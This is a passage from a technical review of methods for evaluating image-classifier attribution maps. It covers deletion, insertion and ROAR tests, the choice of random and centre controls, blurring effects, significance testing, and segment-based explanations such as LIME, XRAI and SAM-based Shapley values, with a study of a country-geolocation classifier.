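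The two sets of results are consistent if the classifier has trouble with speckled images until it has trained on them. ROAR includes that training but the ordinary deletion test doesn't, so a scattered random order is easy to beat in ROAR and hard to beat in ordinary deletion. It is also easy to beat in an ordinary insertion test, because a few scattered pixels on a blurred background help the classifier very little.

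Removing pixels in the order a Grad-CAM map ranks them takes out large patches, so randomly scattered pixels are the wrong control for Grad-CAM in all three tests. Random blocks of about the same size would be fairer.

### Blurring a map improves its score

If ROAR favours solid regions, it should be possible to improve a map's score just by smoothing the map. Smoothing adds no knowledge of the model. Song and colleagues express this with the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory:

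$$I(Z;\,k(A)\mid X)\;\le\; I(Z;\,A\mid X)$$

Here $A$ is the attribution map for image $X$, $Z$ is everything about the model and the attribution method, $k$ is any operation on the map alone, and $I$ is again mutual information. So processing the map cannot increase the information it carries about the model.

They then prove that such an operation can still improve the ROAR score. In their example, an image has two pixels, each of which is 0 or 1 at random, and the correct label is the value of pixel 1. The model is equally likely to rely on either pixel. The map gives the scores (2, 1) if the model relies on pixel 1 and (1, 2) if it relies on pixel 2, so the higher score always marks the pixel the model relies on. ROAR removes that pixel. If it removes pixel 1, a retrained classifier can only guess the label, with an accuracy of 50%. If it removes pixel 2, the classifier can still read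 the label from pixel 1, with an accuracy of 100%. The average accuracy is therefore 75%.

The operation $k$ replaces the two scores as follows, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number:

$$(a_1,\,a_2)\;\to\;(a_1+a_2,\;\; a_1+a_2-\varepsilon)$$

The scores always add up to 3, so the new map is always $(3,\,3-\varepsilon)$. It ranks pixel 1 first whatever the model does, so it contains no information about the model. But ROAR now removes pixel 1 every time, and accuracy drops to 50%, which gives the new map the better score.

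The operation improves the score only because the new map happens to favour the pixel that carries the label. An operation that always ranked pixel 2 first would have made the score worse. The proof therefore shows that ROAR can fail in this way, but experiments are needed to test whether ordinary blurring has the same effect on photographs.

Slightly blurring an attribution map usually improves its score in deletion tests. Song and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel to nine kinds of map on three datasets, and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. This gave 81 comparisons, each averaged over five runs. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them. It improved the score in 78 with ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels by interpolation to hide their outline. A different filter, which gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood, improved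 74 scores with ROAR and 76 with ROAD. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, some of which were small. The comparisons also share datasets and methods, so they are not 81 independent pieces of evidence. Still, if blurring made no difference, we would expect only about 40 improvements.

They also compared the unblurred maps with one another, measuring roughness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the removal mask. Roughness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. However, each comparison includes only a handful of methods, and smooth maps might simply be better maps. The blurring experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the smoothness without changing the model or the attribution method.

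Grad-CAM was the only method that did not consistently gain from blurring. Its maps start on a coarse grid and are already about as smooth as this filter could make them. Grad-CAM probably benefits from this smoothness even without blurring, which is a problem when comparing it with a pixel-level method. Song and colleagues recommend publishing each map's total variation next to its ROAR score.

### A random order that beat Grad-CAM

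Two applied studies show how a scattered control can affect an ordinary deletion test. They share two authors and use nearly identical small networks and much the same test procedure. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained their network to recognise 38 hand signs. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained theirs to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, mostly from photographs of leaves.

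| | Hand signs, deletion | Hand signs, insertion | Plant disease, deletion | Plant disease, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | 0.225 | 0.902 |

For hand signs, Grad-CAM clearly beat the random order on both deletion and insertion. For plant disease, deleting random pixels did more damage than deleting those Grad-CAM ranked highest, and Grad-CAM's lead on insertion was small.

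Mandal and colleagues explain the deletion result by what the photographs show. A leaf fills most of the frame and has signs of disease all over, so the test can remove the patch that Grad-CAM ranks highest and still leave plenty of diseased tissue. A hand sign, by contrast, depends on a few fingers in one place.

This explains why Grad-CAM's deletion score is so much worse for leaves than for hands, but it doesn't fully explain why the random order did better. If the evidence were spread evenly over the leaf and deletion only removed it, every order should remove it at about the same rate. Something else must make scattered deletion more harmful. The random scores also suggest this, because they are almost equal in the two studies (0.211 and 0.225) although the images have little in common.

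The network's sensitivity to noise may well explain the result for random pixels. Mandal and colleagues tested the same classifier on photographs damaged in several ways, at five levels each. Blur lowered its accuracy by 9 percentage points on average, while random noise lowered it by 36 and darkening by 34. At the highest level of noise, it got only 20% of the images right. Deleting scattered pixels adds a kind of noise to the entire leaf, whereas deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order leaves most of the leaf clean until late in the test.

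The strength of that noise depends on what replaces the pixels. Both papers mention a blurred baseline, but the deletion test almost certainly used a harsher filling, perhaps a single colour such as grey or black. Deleting a random 30% of the pixels produces the same kind of image as inserting a random 70%, so if both tests used the same replacement image, a random order should get about the same AUC on each. The plant-disease AUCs are 0.225 for deletion and 0.902 for insertion. Scattered pixels of one colour would act like noise on the leaf, and black ones would also darken it. The network performs badly under both conditions.

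The random orders are poorly documented. Ahmed and Syfullah say only that their control ranks the pixels arbitrarily, and Mandal and colleagues don't describe how they drew theirs. "Random order" normally means that each pixel gets its own random rank, which would scatter the deletions. In the plant study, the control covered only 50 images and the maps 200, so the choice of images could explain part of the small insertion gap (0.932 against 0.902).

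Mandal and colleagues conclude that insertion and the average drop in confidence are the more informative measures for leaves, and that the maps do better than the control on both. But insertion scores can differ only slightly between the maps and the control, probably because the network already recognises many of the blurred photographs the test starts from. The paper reports the average drop for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ but not for the random control, so the maps cannot be compared with the control on that measure.

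A control made of random blocks would settle much of this. If deleting random blocks the size of Grad-CAM's patches also did more damage than deleting in Grad-CAM's order, the problem would be the map, and if it did less, the problem would be the scattering. Neither study ran this control, so the plant result is not good evidence for or against the map. The hand-sign result is more convincing, especially on deletion, where a scattered order tends to be hard to beat. The insertion result is weaker evidence, because on VGG16 even a fixed blob with no connection to the model did far better than scattered pixels.

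### Maps that only mark the centre

That fixed blob is itself a useful control because it doesn't depend on the photograph or the classifier. Danese and colleagues made it from a Gaussian whose standard deviation is a quarter of the image's width.

One test measured how well the centre map locates regions that experts had marked in advance: defects in industrial products and tumours in tissue samples. The score was the AUROC, which is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked region ranks above a random pixel just outside it. A random map scores 0.50. The centre map scored 0.69 and 0.67 on two sets of industrial photographs, and 0.68 on crops of tissue. The photographers, or the researchers who cropped the tissue images, presumably kept the defect or tumour near the middle. On whole tissue slides, where a tumour can be anywhere, the centre map's score fell to 0.56.

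On the tissue crops, eight of the thirteen real attribution methods scored lower than the centre map, including RISE at 0.62 and LIME at 0.60. Danese and colleagues' own method, WaFR, repeatedly divides the regions whose masking changes the output most. It scored 0.684 on these crops, compared with 0.681 for the centre map, but was far ahead on the industrial photographs (0.92 and 0.96). A score of 0.68 could look like a success if the only control were a random map.

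In the deletion test, the centre map did no better than the random map on the same three sets of images, with scores of 0.99 against 0.96, 0.92 against 0.93, and 0.95 against 0.90. The centre map often falls on the region a person would point to, but removing pixels in its order doesn't lower the classifier's output any faster than removing them in the random map's order.

In the insertion test, by contrast, the centre map had an AUC of 0.576 on ResNet-50 and ordinary ImageNet photographs. This was higher than the scores of two of the thirteen real methods and much higher than the random map's 0.352, so the baseline for that test is 0.576.

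Some benchmarks avoid the problem by design. GridPG puts four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measures what fraction of the map's positive score falls in the correct quarter. The centre map covers all four quarters equally, so it scores 0.25, the same as a random map.

### Metrics that miss the difference, and tests of significance

A metric is of little use if it can't distinguish real maps from random ones, and deletion sometimes can't. Nieradzik and colleagues found that a random map scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on the standard deletion test. In Danese and colleagues' results for VGG16, a random map scored 0.090 on deletion, better than eleven of the thirteen methods, but it scored worse than all thirteen on insertion.

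Sometimes a map scores little better than random because of how the metric handles its values. The energy-based pointing game, a localisation measure, calculates the share of a map's positive score that falls inside a box around the marked region. On one of the industrial sets, RISE got 0.021 and the random map 0.019. When Danese and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of pixels in each map, RISE got 0.585 and the random map still got 0.019. RISE had ranked the right pixels highest, but it also gives small positive scores to the rest of the image, and over millions of pixels these outweigh the highest ones.

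The opposite error is possible in the original pointing game. If several pixels tie for the highest score and the tester counts a hit when any of them is on the object, a uniform map gets a perfect score. Danese and colleagues pick one of the tied pixels at random to prevent this.

Large steps can also hide a difference. A defect may cover less than 0.01% of a large photograph. A deletion test that removes 1% at a time can remove the whole defect in its first step, so the result is the same whether the map ranked the defect first or only near the top. For large images, Danese and colleagues start with tiny steps and make each one larger than the last.

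Even when a metric separates the two kinds of map, the difference could be due to chance. Danese and colleagues check this by comparing each method with the random map in a paired sign-flip test. They first calculate the difference between the two scores on each image. If the method were no better than the random map, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so they flip the signs at random many times and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Comparing scores on the same image removes the large differences between easy and hard images.

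Small samples can't produce a convincing result on this test. If the method wins on all five images, 2 of the 32 possible patterns of signs are that extreme, so the p-value is 0.0625. With many comparisons, a useless method can pass by chance. If thirteen useless methods each had a 5% chance of passing, and the tests were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one passed. Holm's correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

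The images also need to be independent. Several crops from one tissue slide show much the same tissue, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. Danese and colleagues repeated their comparisons between methods after averaging over related images, and 94 of 99 had the same result.

A significant result shows only that a map beats the control used in that test. One comparison involving WaFR has a well-matched control. Whole patches of tissue were deleted from 30 tumour slides, either in WaFR's order or in random order, so the pieces were the same size in both cases. WaFR's deletion score was better by 0.043, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.064. The difference is clear but modest, which the interval shows better than a p-value would.

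### Cropping instead of masking

Another way to test a region is to cut it out of the photograph and show the classifier nothing else. Dabkowski and Gal proposed this because a mask with a finely detailed outline can mislead a classifier by itself. They take the smallest rectangle that contains the whole highlighted region, stretch it to the size the classifier expects, and record the probability $p$ of the class. If the rectangle covers a fraction $a$ of the photograph, the score is

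$$s = \log\big(\max(a,\,0.05)\big) - \log(p)$$

A low score is good because it means a small crop was enough for a confident answer. The floor of 0.05 stops tiny crops from dominating the results.

For crops above the floor, the score is $\log(a/p)$, so a smaller area can make up for a lower probability. Suppose the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.60 for the whole photograph. A crop of a quarter of the area gets the same score if the probability falls to 0.15, but the classifier's top prediction may well be a different class by then. The area and the probability are therefore worth reporting separately.

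Dabkowski and Gal included three boxes as controls in their test of GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. They also counted how often each method's box overlapped too little with a box a person had drawn around the object.

| Source of the box | Crop score (low is good) | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 1.366 | 59.7% |
| Central box, half the area | 0.645 | 46.3% |
| Gradient map | 0.451 | 41.7% |
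| Excitation backpropagation | 0.415 | 39.0% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's method | 0.318 | 36.9% |
| Box drawn by a person | 0.284 | 0% |

The central box does surprisingly well, given that it depends on neither the photograph nor the model. Nearly all of its gain over the whole photograph comes from the area term, since halving the area lowers the score by 0.693 and the total gain is 0.721. The remaining 0.028 means that GoogLeNet was slightly better at recognising the object when given only the middle half of the picture. The central box also had a lower localisation error than class activation mapping, whose error was 48.1%.

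The hand-drawn box scored best, though it also contains no information about GoogLeNet. A good crop score is therefore evidence that the region is enough to produce the classifier's answer, but not that the classifier relied on that region in the full photograph. Any method that finds objects well should get a good crop score.

None of the three boxes matches the area of the crops from the attribution maps. A better control would use many random crops with the same width and height as the map's crop, and a second set near the centre.

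Cropping leaves no gaps to fill. Classifiers also commonly train on resized random crops, so a cropped photograph is probably closer to their training data than one with holes in it. But cropping and resizing can change an object's size and proportions, which masking does not. If a road sign 56 pixels wide is cut out and enlarged to 224 pixels, it covers sixteen times the area it did before, and a network that gave the sign a low probability in the street scene may now give it a high one. The rise would then be due to the enlargement, not the removal of the street. Dabkowski and Gal also ignore the original proportions when they resize, so a long, thin crop comes out badly distorted.

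The rectangle can also include much that the map didn't highlight. If a map marks two small patches in opposite corners, the smallest rectangle around both is almost the whole photograph. Masking everything outside the two patches would test the patches themselves. To separate the effect of enlarging the crop from the effect of removing its surroundings, the tester can compare the enlarged crop with the same crop shown at its original size and position on a plain background. But the tester then has to choose what replaces the removed pixels.

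## Cutting a heat map into object-like pieces

In a street scene, one red Grad-CAM blob may cover a road sign, part of the wall behind it and a stretch of pavement. The map alone doesn't show which of these the classifier used. One way to separate them is to run a segmentation model on the same photograph and keep the segments where the map is reddest. After this attribute-first approach, a deletion or insertion test can check whether the segments affect the classifier's output.

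Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, using a classifier that predicts the country where a street photograph was taken. They wanted to know whether the classifier relies on the same kinds of clues as players of GeoGuessr, an online game about guessing where a picture was taken.

### A classifier for three countries

The photographs come from OpenStreetView-5M, a collection of over five million street-level images from 225 countries. Durrieu and colleagues chose France, India and Japan. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on 100,000 photographs, a third from each country. The model identified the correct country for 87.4% of test images, and for 86.3% of the 600 photographs (200 per country) used in the experiments on object-like pieces.

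It is harder to explain a classifier's prediction in terms of objects when it is predicting a country than when it is predicting a cow. *OpenStreetView 5M* (Astruc, 2024) describes geolocation as combining many clues, such as signs, architecture, climate and vegetation, whereas ordinary image classification often concerns a single object. Some of these clues have no outline. For example, traffic keeps right in France and left in India and Japan, and a classifier could pick up that layout without depending on any particular car or sign.

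### From the map to the boxes

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for the predicted country and keep the top few per cent of its pixels.
2. Run a segmentation model on the photograph to get candidate segments.
3. Score each segment by how strongly the map highlights it, and discard those below a minimum.
4. Remove near-duplicates among the segments that overlap.
5. Draw a rectangle around each remaining segment and widen it slightly.

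The map only selects among the segments and doesn't change their outlines.

The cut-off in step 1 is a percentile, so the same share of every photograph passes, whether the evidence is one small sign or a whole hillside. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) reports that the best percentile for maps of tumours in MRI scans ranged from 71 to 96, so the ideal red area was 29% of one scan and 4% of another. Finding those values required the true outline of each tumour, and someone explaining a country classifier has no such outline. Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), in *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, instead cut at a fixed score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets the area vary but depends on the map's highest value. Durrieu and colleagues chose their percentile by trying several on a validation set and comparing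 how much of the image each one covered and how well the resulting regions did on faithfulness tests.

For step 2 they compared three versions of the Segment Anything Model (SAM): the lightweight MobileSAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3. SAM outlines objects and parts of objects without naming them. SAM 3 also accepts concepts as prompts, and they used a language model to extract about 200 concepts from a GeoGuessr guidebook.

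Step 4 compares overlapping segments using a variant of intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area). Two slightly different outlines of one car share nearly all their area, so this step removes one of them. A number plate covers perhaps 2% of the car, so it stays in the list alongside the car. This preserves small details, but it also means the pieces can overlap.

The rectangles in step 5 include more than the object. A round sign 20 pixels across covers about 314 pixels. With a margin of 5 pixels on each side, its box covers 900, and nearly two thirds of that is wall or sky. The share of background is even larger for a thin, diagonal road marking. If covering the box changes the classifier's answer, the cause may be the sign or the background. Some margin is reasonable because attribution often gathers along edges, and *XRAI* (2019) widens its segments by 5 pixels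 for this reason. A rectangle also avoids leaving a sign-shaped hole.

### How the score ranks a segment

The score in step 3 is the geometric mean of three numbers:

$$s = \sqrt[3]{\,o \cdot \bar a \cdot a_c\,}$$

Here $o$ is the fraction of the segment that lies above the cut-off in the map, $\bar a$ is the segment's mean attribution, and $a_c$ is the attribution at its geometric centre. If these values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, their product is 0.24 and the score is 0.62.

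An ordinary average would give 0.63, so the choice hardly matters for a segment like this, but it matters a lot when one value is close to zero. For example, the geometric centre of a crash barrier on a bend may lie on the road, outside the barrier. If the overlap is 0.9 and the mean attribution is 0.8, but the attribution at the centre is 0, the score is 0 and the pipeline discards the barrier. The ordinary average would be 0.57. The same can happen with any ring-shaped or strongly curved object.

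With Grad-CAM, the problem should mostly affect large objects, because the scores vary smoothly over dozens of pixels and the middle of a small ring scores about as high as its rim. SmoothGrad scores can change from one pixel to the next, so a single noisy pixel at the centre can cause a good segment to be removed.

The score also favours small segments. A sign entirely inside the red area, with mean and central attributions of 0.9, scores 0.93. A house front ten times as large, with an overlap of 0.3, a mean attribution of 0.4 and a central attribution of 0.5, scores 0.39, although it contains more than four times as much attribution in total. A high rank therefore indicates dense attribution, and the ranking will understate how much a classifier relies on large, evenly textured surfaces.

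Other selection rules would keep different pieces. Chen, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything Model (SAM) Enhances Pseudo-Labels for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, also use class activation maps to choose among SAM's segments. They keep a segment if the highlighted region covers more than half of it, or if it covers more than 85% of the highlighted region. Suppose a map highlights 1,000 pixels around a cow's head, 900 of them on the cow, and the segment for the whole cow has 5,000 pixels. The region covers only 18% of the cow, but the cow covers 90% of the region, so the rule keeps the whole cow. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025), a paper on finding smoke, requires an intersection over union of at least 0.3. The cow's is 0.18, so that rule would drop it, and Durrieu and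 colleagues' score would probably rank it low for the same reason.

Chen and colleagues use the segments as labels for training a segmentation model, so they want the segments to cover the whole cow even if the classifier used only its head. They report that the rule improved the labels from every method they tried, though it sometimes failed, for example by choosing a segment that contained both a boat and the sea.

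### Selected boxes against random boxes

Durrieu and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy after covering all the selected boxes in a photograph at once (deletion) or everything outside them (insertion). As a control, they averaged the results over ten sets of random boxes per photograph, each similar to the selected set in box sizes and total area. Random boxes are a much fairer control here than scattered pixels would be.

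In every configuration, covering the selected boxes lowered accuracy more than covering random boxes did, and showing only the selected boxes preserved more accuracy. The configurations were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SmoothGrad and Score-CAM with MobileSAM segments, and Grad-CAM++ with each of the three segmenters. The paper's text gives the direction but not the size of these differences. The advantage on insertion is called significant, but no statistical test is mentioned. With 600 photographs, an accuracy of about 60% has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a small gap could be due to chance. All the configurations also use the same photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across different photographs would be.

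A classifier that labelled every image "Japan" would be right a third of the time, so the useful range of accuracy runs from 33% to 86%. An insertion accuracy of 60% would mean that the boxes kept only about half of the classifier's gain over that baseline.

Accuracy can also be misleading for the photographs the classifier got wrong, about 82 of the 600. For these, the map explains the wrong answer. If the boxes contain the evidence for that answer, covering them may correct the prediction and raise accuracy, so a good map would score badly. This probably makes the maps look slightly worse than they are. Measuring how often the classifier kept its original answer would avoid the problem.

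The choice of percentile works in the opposite direction, because Durrieu and colleagues tuned it partly on faithfulness and so picked a setting at which the selected regions did well on this kind of test. Tuning one number is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, especially if the validation photographs were separate from the 600, but Durrieu and colleagues don't say whether they were.

### Does the map add anything to the segmenter?

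Unlike the selected boxes, random boxes are placed without using either the attribution map or object outlines. Many will land on empty sky or bare tarmac, while the selected boxes always surround something that SAM has outlined. Signs, vehicles and buildings may well be more useful than a random rectangle for classifying the country. If so, boxes around objects would outperform random boxes even if the attribution map were pure noise.

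Repeating the tests with random segments from the same segmenter would separate the two explanations. The random segments would match the map's selected segments in number and approximate size, and have the same padded boxes around them. Suppose covering the selected boxes lowered accuracy from 86% to 60%, covering random rectangles lowered it to 75%, and covering the boxes around random segments lowered it to 62%. The map would then account for 2 of the 15 points between selected boxes and random rectangles, and the preference for objects would account for the other 13. If covering the random segments lowered accuracy only to 74%, the map would account for 14 of the 15 points. The published results are compatible with either outcome.

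Durrieu and colleagues also presented the study, with the same results, at a 2026 workshop on explainable AI for computer vision. On their poster, they list three limitations: the study lacked stronger baselines that don't use attribution, covered only three countries, and used a convolutional classifier.

The comparison of segmenters has a related problem. SAM 2 did poorly on deletion, and Durrieu and colleagues suggest that it produced too few segments, so the test removed less of the image. SAM 3 produced far more segments than the others and did better on both tests, which they take as a sign that wider coverage captures more of the relevant clues. But removing more of a photograph usually lowers accuracy more, whichever pieces are removed. If boxes covering 10% of the image lower accuracy by 15 points and random boxes of the same area lower it by 5, the selected boxes lead by 10 points.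 If boxes covering 40% lower it by 35 points and random ones by 32, the drop is larger but the lead is only 3 points. So the segmenters should be ranked by their lead over random boxes of equal area. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports a similar effect in maps for segmentation models, where broader maps scored higher on insertion even when they were less selective.

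SAM 3 was also prompted with things from the guidebook that people already know to be useful for identifying countries, so its segments might do well without any attribution map. The random-segment control is therefore more important for SAM 3 than for the other two segmenters.

The researchers relied on their own inspection to judge whether a person would recognise the pieces. They found vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings, but also overlapping pieces, fragments of larger structures and shapeless regions. They leave human evaluation to future work, including whether the classifier's evidence matches what players use. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how one such player, Radu Casapu, placed a photograph in Galicia, in north-western Spain, using the shape of a roof, trees that looked like a eucalyptus forest, and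 flat, wide signposts. A segmenter might outline the signposts, but the roof is part of a house and the forest has no clear boundary.

### Adding up attribution by type of object

SAM's segments have no names unless a prompt supplies them, so it is hard to say what a classifier relies on across thousands of photographs. A segmenter that labels its segments makes this possible. In *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocalization*, Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2021) took a network that predicts where photographs were taken and computed a version of Integrated Gradients for each prediction. For each labelled segment, they divided its share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels by its share of the image. If a building covers 20% of the photograph and contains 300 of the 1,000 pixels, its score is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Pixels scattered at random would give a score of 1 on average.

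The table shows median scores for some of their labels, from a validation set of 25,600 photographs.

| Label | Prediction within 750 km | Prediction further off |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Building | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Person | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| Signboard | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Car | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Grass | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Road | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The low scores for road and grass make sense, since both look much the same in many countries. The high score for sky is odd. Theiner and colleagues suspected that the network was responding to rooftops and mountain ridges, and that some of the important pixels fell just on the sky side of the boundary. When they widened every segment by 3 pixels, the median for mountains rose from 1.03 to 1.42, which fits that explanation.

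The low score for signboards is weak evidence about whether the network reads the small signs that GeoGuessr players rely on, because Theiner and colleagues left out every segment that covered less than a tenth of the photograph, and few road signs are that big. The score for people is higher when the network is wrong, and they suggest that people can mislead it. That may be true, but photographs of people may also show less of the place.

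Syukron, Ekaputra and Widhianingsih (2026), in *GeoSEAN*, applied much the same ratio to a classifier that picks among eleven Southeast Asian countries and was right 85.9% of the time. Their map came from attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of a transformer's layers, and a separate detector drew boxes around objects. The ratio was 0.88 for people, 0.93 for cars, 0.88 for motorcycles and 1.02 for umbrellas, the highest. These values are all close to 1, so the map barely distinguishes the objects from their surroundings. It also can't show why the classifier chose Laos instead of Thailand, because the rollout uses only the image encoder and ignores the small network that picks the country. Syukron and colleagues therefore treat the ratios as measures of overlap, not as causal evidence, and they ran no deletion test.

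A planted cue gives a firmer check because the experimenter knows the classifier had a chance to learn it. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding a watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. They averaged the attribution within each of twelve named segments, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", and ranked the segments in every image. They grouped the results by segment name, so the watermark's changing position didn't matter.

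The watermark stood out once 15% of the zebra photographs had one. At 25%, its average rank was about 2.3 out of twelve, yet accuracy on watermarked and clean test images differed by only 3.6 percentage points. Hinns and Martens conclude that the segments reveal a shortcut before it shows up in accuracy. This is plausible because a watermark can shift the probabilities without changing many labels. But comparing accuracy on the two test sets amounts to a deletion test with a perfect replacement image, and by that measure the watermark mattered little at 25%. The maps may have detected a weak influence early, or they may have exaggerated it. Measuring how much the probabilities change when the watermark is removed would help to distinguish these two explanations.

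The method also had an advantage, because "watermark" was on the list of segments to look for. If the investigator hadn't thought of watermarks, the table would have had no row for them. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that missing objects, wrong labels and segments of the wrong size can weaken the results, and that choosing good prompts takes expertise.

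## Segmenting the image first and scoring each piece

The country-recognition study computed a heat map and then picked out the segments under its reddest parts. Other methods divide the photograph into pieces before they probe the classifier, then score each piece as a whole, usually by hiding and showing it. Every score belongs to a region with a definite outline, so nobody has to interpret a blob that spans a sign and a wall. But the division limits what the method can find, because if a whole cow is one piece, no score can show that the classifier used only the head.

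### LIME's superpixels

The best-known early method is LIME, from 2016, which switches off random selections of superpixels and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes its default settings. The Quickshift algorithm makes the superpixels by grouping pixels that are close in both colour and position. LIME then makes 1,000 copies of the photograph. In each copy, every superpixel has an even chance of being switched off, or filled with its own average colour. Copies that keep most of the photograph count for more in the fit. The viewer usually sees the five superpixels with the highest positive weights.

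If all copies counted equally, the weight of superpixel $j$ would approach

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=0]$$

where $z_j$ is 1 when the superpixel is visible and 0 when it is off. This is the average output with the piece minus the average output without it.

The scores therefore depend on where the superpixel boundaries fall. For example, suppose a detector outputs 1 when all of a road sign is visible and 0 otherwise. If one superpixel contains the whole sign, its score is 1. If the sign extends over $p$ superpixels, showing one of them changes the output only when the other $p-1$ are also visible, so each scores about $1/2^{p-1}$. With four superpixels, each scores about 0.125, although the photograph and the detector are the same. If the classifier also made slight use of the wall, a piece of wall could then outrank every part of the sign. Garreau and Mardaoui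 proved the formula and confirmed it with LIME on handwritten digits.

A uniform patch of sky looks almost the same after LIME replaces it with its average colour, so the patch can score close to zero even if the classifier depends on it.

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tried several superpixel algorithms on biological images and found that the parts LIME selected varied strongly. Quickshift, the default, agreed least with the areas a person had marked, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. This favours Compact-Watershed for recognisable pieces, but it doesn't show which selection was closer to what the classifier used. *LIMEcraft* (2021) adds that noise in a photograph can change the sizes of the superpixels and so the area that LIME marks as relevant. It addresses this by letting people select the superpixels by hand.

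### XRAI's ranking of regions

*XRAI* reduces the dependence on one division by using six. It runs a colour-based segmentation algorithm at six scales, which produces small and large regions that overlap heavily. It also computes Integrated Gradients from both a black and a white reference image, so that neither dark nor bright pixels automatically score nothing. Then it starts with an empty mask $M$ and repeatedly adds the region $s$ with the highest attribution per new pixel:

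$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s\setminus M|}\sum_{i\in s\setminus M}A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The regions are ranked by the order in which they join the mask. The published scores come from a close variant that averages over the whole enlarged mask.

Adding up attributions over a region can correct for misleading pixel scores. Suppose revealing a cat raises the probability of "cat" from almost 0 to 1, and then revealing a dog beside it lowers the probability to 0.6. The dog's attributions should add up to about −0.4, even if many of its pixels have positive scores. Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME does something similar. For sufficiently smooth models, its score for each superpixel is close to the sum of Integrated Gradients over that superpixel.

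The *XRAI* paper compared the methods on two kinds of test. One starts with a blurred photograph, sharpens the highest-ranked areas first, and tracks how the classifier's probability changes as the image's compressed file size grows. The other measures how well the map matches outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Sharpening test, ResNet-50 | Match with object outlines (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
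| Integrated Gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.729 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.742 |
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.836 |

XRAI was slightly worse than Grad-CAM at restoring the classifier's answer but much better at following objects. It uses the same Integrated Gradients attributions as the first row, so the improved match with objects must come from the regions. The rise from 0.575 to 0.749 on the sharpening test is harder to interpret. Sums over regions may be more reliable than single pixels, but solid regions also tend to help a classifier more than scattered pixels do, however they are chosen.

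### Shapley values for SAM's segments

Superpixels follow colour and seldom contain a whole object. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Explain Any Concept* (2023), replaced them with segments from SAM, and scored each segment by its Shapley value. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing the segments one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of a segment is the average change in the output at the moment it appears:

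$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big]$$

where $C$ is the set of $n$ segments and $u(S)$ is the probability of the class when only the segments in $S$ are visible.

Shapley values handle duplicate evidence well. In the earlier example of two identical cows, where either one was enough for the answer, the first cow added raises the probability by 0.88 and the second by 0.02. Each cow's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.45, even though deleting one cow lowers the probability by only 0.02.

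The number of possible sets doubles with every segment, so Sun and colleagues estimate the values from 50,000 random samples. Running these through ResNet-50 itself took more than 24 hours per photograph, so they train a small stand-in model for each photograph. It takes the list of visible segments as input and approximates the real network's features, which then go through the real network's last layer. That cut the time to about four minutes. A linear stand-in took about half a minute on ImageNet and scored only slightly worse, with an insertion AUC of 78.1% against 81.8%.

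In the main comparison, Explain Any Concept had an insertion AUC of 83.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% for LIME. Its lead was much smaller on deletion, where lower is better, at 23.8% against 25.3%. The results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, followed the same pattern. Explain Any Concept has an advantage over gradient methods in these tests because it computes its scores by hiding segments, and the tests hide and reveal segments in the order of those scores.

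Six graduate students then compared eight explanations for each of 200 photographs and picked the one they found most understandable. Three students saw each photograph. At least two of them agreed on 184 photographs, choosing Explain Any Concept for 137 of these and the runner-up for 13. But Explain Any Concept was the only one of the eight that used SAM's outlines, so the students may have been choosing the outlines rather than the Shapley values. Including a ninth explanation that showed a randomly chosen SAM segment would have tested this.

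### DSEG-LIME and its tree of segments

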